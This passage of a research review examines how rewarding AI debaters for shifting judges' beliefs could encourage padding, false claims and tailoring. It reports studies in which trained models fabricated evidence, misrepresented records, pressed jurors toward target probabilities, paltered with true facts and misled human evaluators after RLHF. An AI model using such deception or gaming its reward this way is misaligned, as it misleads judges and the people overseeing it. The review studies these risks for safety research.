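Reinforcement learning would avoid this limit because it would change the persuading model itself, and each round would start from the kind of reply that scored well in the last one. Selection leaves the model as it was, so it keeps producing the same range of drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues also think their result understates what a reward model could do, because all the drafts at a given turn came from the same prompt. The reward model could never choose an evidence-heavy reply over a story written under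 a different prompt, although the choice of prompt had a large effect on the number of claims. Training could change a debater's whole approach.

The researchers estimated how much a persuader might shift attitudes by looking at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training method. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and a larger share of their claims was inaccurate.

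### AI at human length and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether AI's ability to produce so many claims explains why it persuades better than people do. The study collected 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten UK policy stances with either a leading AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI followed the evidence-based prompt that had worked best in the earlier study.

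The AI outperformed every group of people. It led ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could earn bonuses for persuading people.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's attitude, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. In a second condition, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters' speed and message length.

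| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are estimates, calculated from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, or 54%. The last column compares each group with the AI in the same experiment, so its figure for uncoached debaters differs from the 4.6 above, which pools several experiments.

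With the restrictions in place, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted AI's and reported learning less by a similar margin. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims explained 75%, so a false claim seems to have helped about as much as a true one.

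The restricted AI made more claims per word than the unrestricted AI (roughly 3.4 per 100 words, against 1.9) but persuaded less. A debate with a strict word limit could therefore have denser arguments and still change beliefs less.

The experiment changed length, speed and claim count together, so it cannot show that claims alone made the difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared words and claims statistically, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But the coached debaters persuaded people just as well as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims, so either each of their claims must have been more persuasive or they must have persuaded people in other ways.

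Each further claim also seems to add less persuasion than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues fit persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point gap between the two versions of the AI, a doubling adds about 2.6 points. An extra claim would then add about 0.3 points for a debater who already makes 12, and 0.1 for one who makes 37. The reward for another claim never reaches zero, and extra claims take an AI almost no effort to write.

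### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations in the 2026 study and note that their data do not distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

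The explanations have different consequences for debate training. If judges learn something from each claim, a reward that encourages more claims will at least leave them better informed, though they may still overlook how selectively the debater chose its claims. If each judge responds to one well-matched argument, most of the other claims waste that judge's time. If judges respond to the number of claims itself, the reward encourages padding, and a debater could raise its score with claims irrelevant to the proposition.

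The matching explanation can produce the same diminishing returns as the data. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a given listener. The chance of including at least one convincing claim is then 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. However, if this explanation is right, a persuader who knows something about the listener should be able to pick a better argument, but giving models personal data added less than half a point in the 2025 study.

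A good test would replace half of a debater's claims with true but irrelevant statements, keeping the total number the same. Persuasion should barely fall if judges respond to the number of claims, but fall a lot if they learn from each one. Researchers could also find the argument that works best on each listener and present it alone. If longer lists persuade because they are more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, that one argument should do nearly as well as the full list.

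The closest experiments so far concern conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A GPT-4 model then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence in it before and after. In the standard version, confidence fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. Other participants were given a version with one feature changed.

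One version told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and from 26.2 claims to 17.7. Confidence fell by 13.8 points with the shorter replies. If each claim added 0.30 points to the effect, as in the UK political conversations, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger than with the longer replies, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger.

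This result is evidence against the idea that each claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion, but not against diminishing returns. Under the doubling rule above, the shorter replies should have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of the interval. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. The model also chose what to leave out, keeping most of its evidence and cutting much of its rapport-building, so the participants still saw a concentrated version of the case. And 17.7 claims may already seem like a lot, in which case a listener who judges by the number of claims would hardly notice the change.

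In a second version, the model had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, against about 13 in the other versions. Confidence fell by only 3.8 points, so fluent, friendly text is evidently not enough to produce a larger change. But the instruction removed both the content of the evidence and the appearance of having a lot of it, so we would expect a smaller effect whether people were learning from the evidence or responding to the number of claims.

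Another finding fits less well with the idea that people changed their minds because they learned new information. People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their belief about as much as people who had not, though they should have had less to learn. The model may have told them things that earlier critics had not, since it could answer the specific reasons each person gave.

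*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that content matters. The models in the study could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. If listeners responded to the number of arguments regardless of content, the models could have replaced false claims with true but weak ones and stayed almost as persuasive. The evidence is indirect, because the instruction may also have led the models to make fewer claims.

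Overall, the conspiracy experiments suggest that people respond to relevant evidence, and that having the right evidence matters more than having a lot of it. They do not show that this holds for debates on contested propositions. Many popular conspiracy theories are contradicted by specific evidence that a well-informed model can produce. On a contested proposition, there may be no decisive fact for either side to cite, so a debater might gain more by presenting many weak points.

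### Claims that go unanswered

In American policy debate, a competitive format for school and university teams, many speakers talk so fast that an untrained listener can barely follow them. Debaters call this "spreading". It helps them win because many judges treat unanswered arguments as conceded. A team that makes ten arguments can win on the two its opponents had no time to answer, even if those two were the weakest.

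The same tactic would work in AI debate whenever a claim takes fewer words to make than to refute. If each debater has 300 words per turn, a claim takes 25 words, and a proper rebuttal takes 75, one debater can make 12 claims and the other can answer only four. If the judge treats the remaining eight as established, the first debater benefits from claims that no one has examined. The benefit of density would therefore depend partly on the opponent's word limit.

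Spreading would also undermine part of the original case for debate, which was that the judge has to settle only the last point in dispute. A debater who makes a dozen separate claims gives the judge a dozen possible disputes to settle. The opponent could attack the weakest claim and hope that the judge starts to doubt the others. Whether that works depends on how judges generalise from one bad claim. The one-sided experiments don't test this because they have no opponent to expose a bad claim.

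A belief-shift reward could also push both debaters to make more claims without giving either an advantage. Suppose that the doubling rule from one-sided conversations carries over, and that one side's effect subtracts from the other's. If both debaters make 37 claims, their effects cancel out. A debater who cut back to 12 would lose about 4 points, so neither has a reason to make fewer. The judge would have to read 74 claims, and because the average belief shift would stay near zero, developers would have to look at the transcripts to see the problem.

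Human judges may react differently when both sides do this. If they cannot check most of the claims, they might stop counting claims and rely on their first impressions, or discount both debaters. The 2026 experiments allowed a median of 14 minutes per conversation, so a judge who did nothing but read 74 claims would have about 11 seconds for each.

### Survey participants and paid judges

All of these results come from people whom researchers paid to take part in a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in such studies has not carried over to the real world. He points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models, so if the models were as effective as the studies suggest, we should see the results.

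A field experiment published in November 2026 supports the objection. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its aim. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the stealth chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

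Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots cannot force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. In debate training, however, developers would pay judges to read arguments on a set topic from debaters who are openly trying to persuade them. The larger of Kalla's two effects is therefore the better guide to how judges would respond.

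Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them does not seem to protect people much. Costello and colleagues told some participants in the conspiracy experiments beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and confidence in the theory still fell by 9.1 points. When they presented the exchange as a debate between the participant and the AI, confidence fell by 11.9 points. Neither result differed clearly from the 10.9-point fall in the standard version. However, these participants argued with an AI themselves, which is a different task from judging a debate between two AIs.

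Professional judges would also differ from survey participants because they would judge many debates. After a hundred debates, they might learn to ignore padding, or they might get tired and start to skim. Skimming would make the number of claims matter more, since it is one of the few things a reader can still notice. Researchers could test which effect occurs by adding irrelevant claims to some debates and comparing how much experienced and new judges reward them.

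### Philosophical propositions

Every issue in the two Hackenburg studies was political, and political arguments can draw on statistics, precedents and forecasts. Arguments about many philosophical propositions have much less of this material. Someone arguing that a person would survive having their mind copied into a computer would rely mostly on thought experiments, distinctions and inferences, and would make almost no claims that a fact-checker could count.

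A debater trained on belief shift might steer the debate towards facts that don't settle the main disagreement. If asked to argue that eating meat is wrong, it could fill its turns with figures on slaughter numbers, emissions and antibiotic use. Some of these facts matter, because the morality of eating meat depends partly on what farming does. But the judge may already accept all of them and still be unsure whether animals' interests count as much as people's. The facts could change the judge's rating without helping to resolve that question.

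The debater could also add material that fact-checkers don't count, such as nine thought experiments instead of one, or a list of every philosopher who has held the view. This could work as well as statistics if people respond to the number of arguments, but it might achieve very little if they respond to evidence they can connect to the question.

Existing experiments do not settle which is more likely. The conspiracy dialogues without evidence had a weak effect, but the instructions ruled out reasoned argument as well as facts, and philosophical debaters could still reason. Few of the claims that Costello and colleagues extracted from their GPT-4 conversations were philosophical. Only 4% were about logic or inference, and 6% were moral or political evaluations.

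Developers watching for padding in philosophical debates would therefore need a measure other than information density. They could count the separate arguments and check how many the judge can restate afterwards and connect to the proposition. If a debater makes twelve arguments and the judge can explain only one, the debater has probably been rewarded for something other than the quality of its reasoning.

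## Deception and selective truth

In text conversations about politics, false claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. If a debater gets more reward for making more claims, training therefore gives it little incentive to make true ones. A debater can also mislead a judge with true claims alone, by choosing which facts to mention. Developers who want to discourage this need to distinguish several kinds of misleading statement, because a fact-checker can catch only some of them.

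### One debate turn, five ways

Suppose that a debater has to argue against closing a high street to cars. Its evidence file contains one study of a town that did so. Shop sales fell by 4% in the first year, but by the end of the second year they were 6% above their old level. Over the two years, 12 shops closed and 20 opened. An honest turn might be: "Sales recovered by the second year, but they fell by 4% in the first, and some small shops cannot survive a year like that." Here are five misleading versions:

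| Move | What the debater tells the judge | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | "I have seen no figures for the second year." | The debater has seen them and wants the judge to think otherwise. |
| Fabrication | "In a survey of 300 local shopkeepers, most wanted the cars back." | The file contains no such survey. |
| Misrepresentation | "The study found a lasting 4% fall in sales." | The study is real, but the fall was temporary. |
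| Paltering | "Sales fell by 4% in the first year, and 12 shops closed within two." | Both statements are true, but the debater leaves out the recovery and the 20 new shops. |
| Honest error | "By the second year, sales were 6% below their old level." | The debater misread the table and believes this. |

These categories can overlap. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the debater believes, while fabrication and misrepresentation depend on how the claim relates to the evidence. A survey that a debater knowingly invents is both a fabrication and a lie. But a language model can also invent a survey without recognizing that it has done so, which researchers call hallucination. A fact-checker with the evidence file could catch every version in the table except paltering.

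A belief-shift reward does not depend on these differences. A judge who hears that sales were 6% below their old level will react the same way whether the debater misread the table or lied about it, so the debater earns the same reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to truth, and that this leads to paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. A debater using weasel words could tell the judge that "many people have doubts about the closure", which sounds damaging but is too vague for a fact-checker to test.

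### A prosecutor trained on belief shift

On most topics, a researcher who suspects a fabrication has to search for a source that may not exist. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the persuader a fixed list of evidence. They built 1,221 games, 1,121 for training and 100 for testing, from the records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

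In each game, the model in training plays the prosecutor and sees all the evidence. It is instructed to reveal whatever most increases the probability of conviction and to "Be honest about what you present." A larger model plays the juror, who sees the charge but not the evidence file. The juror is warned that the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror replies and reports a probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward is the belief shift plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

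Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps. With the stubborn juror, who started at 10%, both models' average belief shift rose from below 50 points to 86. The researchers checked the arguments against a list of 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned, such as distorting the evidence, threatening the juror and telling the juror what to believe. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

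Training with a more sceptical juror led the smaller model to fabricate evidence more often. It did so in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all games after training with the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror's instructions were to discount vague arguments and hold out for specific, well-supported proof, but to trust whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed. Inventing specific evidence was therefore an effective way to persuade this juror.

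In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "A public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence file, and the trial took place before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist. The prosecutor also misrepresented real evidence. It told the juror that only one of the men could enter the room where the bag was found, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door.

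The prosecutor also claimed that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Wei and colleagues call this belief coercion, and it was among the strategies that increased most. Suggesting a number targets the measurement directly, because the reward depends on the number the juror reports. A language model may be especially prone to repeating a figure it has just read, so this tactic might work less well on people.

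The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they weren't trained on, one where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled. A debater trained to shift beliefs might likewise fabricate more in tasks unrelated to debate.

Honest methods could also earn a high reward. Across 8,800 games, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt, Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals were associated with a higher final belief, as were misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information. These are correlations, and a prosecutor may build a logical argument on an invented witness, so each strategy's contribution is hard to isolate. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could reinforce whichever effective strategies were easiest for the model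 to discover. A prosecutor can keep inventing witnesses after using all the real evidence in a case.

The language model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, this time with access to the evidence. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its audit verdicts on 30 games. However, those games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, not from the runs with the most fabrication. Auditing errors still seem unlikely to explain a rise from one fabrication per game to six.

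These results show that a belief-shift reward can encourage fabrication when the judge trusts the evidence and nobody else can check it. They don't measure how often a debater would fabricate if its opponent had the same file, or if the judge were a person who knew that Victorian pubs had no video cameras.

### Lies and failures of recognition

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize their own fabrications. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at each of three checkpoints, at the start, middle and end of training. They then showed the claims to all three checkpoints of that model and asked whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

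The researchers asked the model about its claims in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence outside the game. In the in-role version, the researchers replayed the game up to the moment before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and ask the prosecutor for a truthful answer. If the model identifies a claim as false when asked directly but still uses it in an argument, that is evidence of deception. If it identifies the claim as true even when asked directly, hallucination is more likely.

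The models recognized some of their fabrications and missed others. Fabrications from later in training were easier to spot, so they seem to have become more blatant. Yet on a fixed set of claims, models from later in training recognized fewer fabrications. The models also made more mistakes in role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination contribute to the fabrication.

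The in-role errors are difficult to interpret. Wei and colleagues read them as a sign that pressure makes hallucination worse, but some may be further deception, because a prosecutor who is lying has a reason to keep lying when the judge interrupts. The direct question avoids that problem, but every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would also appear to have lost its ability to recognize fabrications.

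Developers could not rely on a debater's own account of whether its claims are true, because the models' answers became less accurate as training went on. Training the models to recognize fabrications would not be enough either. When Wei and colleagues trained them to do this almost perfectly, they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

### False claims in conversations with people

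Models also tend to make more false claims when they become more persuasive to people. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Counting any rating above 50 as accurate, 81% of the claims passed. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points:

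| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Llama models' replies with a reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to fabricate | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

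Asking for evidence could also reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Those conversations also contained about four times as many claims, so a participant would have read roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

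Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of whatever caused the extra persuasion, rather than its cause. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims persuaded people more.

The fabrication experiment makes a large benefit from a small increase in lying unlikely, but it provides little information about what a debater could gain by inventing most of its evidence. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 0.3. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim every two conversations if each contains 20 claims.

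A model that has to state many specific facts may soon run out of those it can state reliably and start making claims it is more likely to get wrong. Accuracy would then fall as the number of claims rose, even if being false made no claim more persuasive. A belief-shift reward would still reinforce the longer, less accurate list.

Listeners could discourage false claims if they noticed them and lost trust in the speaker. In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A debate judge might have more time and an opposing debater to point out errors, but these results give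 no reason to expect judges to notice many false claims on their own.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If true positions are easier to defend than false ones, a model should change people's minds more when it argues for the truth. Costello and colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories in four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the model that argued against a theory was usually defending the truth.

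In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with most safeguards removed. Arguing for the theories raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against them lowered it by 12.1, a difference that was not significant. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, their confidence rose to 99%, so a belief-shift reward would have given the model 50 points for that conversation.

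Arguing against the theories did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for the theories moved 7% that far. Part of this gap may come from the scale. The average participant started at about 55 out of 100, so a 40-point rise would take them to 95, near the maximum, while a 40-point fall would leave them at 15. Even if the gap reflects a real advantage for the truth, a reward based on average belief shift would not reflect it, because many small changes can produce the same average as a few large ones.

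The fourth experiment used four more advanced models and gave them permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Belief change when arguing for | Belief change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the other three, the model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, but the result does not support the idea that inventing more evidence makes a model more persuasive.

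Models could also mislead people without saying much that was false. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, slightly less than the averages for all conversations. A model told to use only accurate information still raised belief somewhat. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements, and distinguish between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion. The high-street debater who mentions 12 closures but not 20 openings is using a locally true claim to support a misleading conclusion.

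The two sides differed much more in their effect on people's willingness to share what they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by only about 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for either model.

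Developers could therefore ask judges what they would defend in public as well as what they believe. This might have favoured the truth in these experiments. But people may hesitate to post about conspiracy theories because it could damage their reputation. On a contested moral question, the same caution could favour the socially safer view, whether or not it has better arguments.

### Training for approval and votes

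Rewarding a model for winning people's approval can have a similar effect to rewarding it for changing their beliefs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Their models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. During training, reward models or simple tests stood in for human approval. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program.

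After training, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the stories, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one and from 47% to 70% with the other. For the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The story models had fabricated evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, evaluators found the fabrications more convincing. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators much less often.

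Flaws in the experiment may explain much of these results. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, and that the model answering the questions received only the opening. In 86% to 88% of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations, so some of the original effect may remain.

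Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic because people often lack time to check long sources. This defence seems weak for ordinary question answering, since developers would normally give a model the document it has to discuss. But no document contains the answer to a contested proposition, and the judge may be unable to check much of the evidence. The flawed experiment may therefore resemble debate training more closely than the corrected one. The corrected experiment also suggests that choosing questions on which judges can check the important facts could reduce the problem.

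In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models to compete for an audience by writing product advertisements, election statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. They trained the model to imitate the winning message and, in the runs below, to predict the audience's comments as well. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages against the original product description, biography or article.

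| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract reports together come from different training runs. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of messages to 2.6%. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation almost tripled. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave "at least 78". Another described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The Llama model's social media posts became more accurate, so competition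 for an audience does not always increase falsehood.

People also preferred the trained Llama model's advertisements, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. Changes to the writing other than false claims must explain most of that preference, because training made only about one more advertisement in 300 misleading.

In these contests, a simulated audience saw two messages side by side, and neither writer could answer the other. The audience chose a winner instead of reporting a change in belief, so the reward was closer to a verdict reward than to a belief-shift reward. Switching to a verdict reward would not by itself make debaters honest.

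### When truth makes no difference to the reward

The human experiments show that people often react in much the same way to false claims as to true ones, though none shows that people find false claims more persuasive. This similarity is enough to stop training from discouraging falsehood, and it can also put honest debaters at a disadvantage.

Suppose a debater drafts ten replies, three of which contain a false claim, and the judge's reaction does not depend on whether the claims are true. The most persuasive draft will contain a false claim 30% of the time, the same as a draft picked at random, so choosing it makes falsehood neither more nor less common.

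Suppose another debater throws away the three false drafts and picks the best of the remaining seven. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will average about 3.1 points better than the average draft, and the best of seven about 2.7 points better. The honest debater therefore averages about 0.4 points less per turn because it has fewer drafts to choose from. Over many rounds, training would tend to remove the habit of checking whether drafts are true.

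Honesty is a greater disadvantage for a debater with little true evidence on its side. If eight of the ten drafts contain a false claim, an honest debater has only two to choose from and can expect a gain of 1.1 points instead of 3.1. This may partly explain why fabrication rose so sharply in Wei and colleagues' trials, where the prosecutor had a short list of evidence. It may also partly explain why telling a model to fabricate did not help it in political conversations, where it could draw on everything it knew. When developers assign the sides of a debate, one debater will often have fewer good facts and therefore more to gain from inventing some.

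## Personalization to the judge

A debater can also raise its reward by tailoring its case to the judge. Researchers use "personalization" for several practices, some of which are more acceptable in honest argument than others.

### Data, reasons and weaknesses

Demographic tailoring uses facts about the judge, such as age, job or party. A debater arguing for a wealth tax to a judge who is a farmer might explain how the tax would treat farmland. This is legitimate as long as the explanation is accurate. The debater might also say, "As a farmer, you know what hard work is worth." This adds nothing to the case for the tax, but it may hold the judge's attention. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) treats signalling that a message is meant for a particular reader as a separate strategy from matching the content to that reader.

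A debater can also answer the reasons a judge has given. If the judge opposes the tax because rich people would move abroad, a debater arguing for it can reply with evidence on how many left when other countries taxed wealth. This is ordinary argument, and a debate without it would be less useful. It can still mislead by omission. If the judge supports the tax only because they overestimate how much money it would raise, the same debater benefits from not correcting the mistake.

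A debater can learn which judges are easy to persuade and argue differently to them. A judge might write, "I'm no good at economics, so I go with what the experts say." The debater could respond by explaining its terms more simply, which would help the judge. It could also invent an expert consensus, because this judge is unlikely to question one.

The difference between learning and exploitation helps distinguish these uses of personalization. A judge has reason to think less of the evidence after finding out that the debater cited experts because the judge seemed easy to impress, but not after finding out that the debater discussed emigration because the judge had asked about it.

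### A debate experiment with personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested demographic tailoring on 900 Americans. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person on one of 30 contested propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random and gave each pair ten minutes for opening statements, rebuttals and conclusions.

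In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 had instructions to "astutely use this information" to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data:

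| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with data to people without data, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The effect of the data alone is the ratio of the two GPT-4 rows, 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or an increase in the odds of about 49%. The 81.2% is easy to mistake for the effect of personalization, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that personalization is "a decisive factor".

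The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in September 2026 (*Author Correction*). The correct p-value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase. With only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, the experiment was too small to show whether personal data made GPT-4 much more persuasive or made no difference.

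Unlike a debate judge, the participants also had to defend an assigned side. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards the side they had defended, so GPT-4 had to overcome the effect of their own arguments. Personal data could therefore be more or less useful for persuading a judge who only reads both cases.

How GPT-4 used the data is unclear. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between debates where it had the data and debates where it didn't. They suspect that it raised different issues when it had the data.

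### Why the estimates differ

Reviews from 2026 still describe the evidence as mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, calls the findings on personalization "conflicting".

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of political conversations with UK adults, which tested three methods of personalization. The first added the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. The second trained the persuading model on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used all of this information to train a reward model and to choose between drafts. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a baseline of 8.5. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

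Two other studies tested written messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss their earlier finding that demographic tailoring did not make political messages more persuasive. They had tested only one model and one prompting method, and thought the result might be a lower bound. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals aimed at the reader's demographic group with generic ones.

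| Study | What the persuader knew | Format | Gain from personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debate with the participant | Odds +48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Initial rating and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Conversation | +0.43 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic facts | Written political message | None found |
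| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Demographic group | Written charity appeal | Higher donations in one of two studies |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A 49% increase in odds can't be compared directly with 0.43 points because the two measures are on different scales. The corrected interval for the odds also includes effects close to zero, so the debate experiment is compatible with a small effect like the one in the UK conversations.

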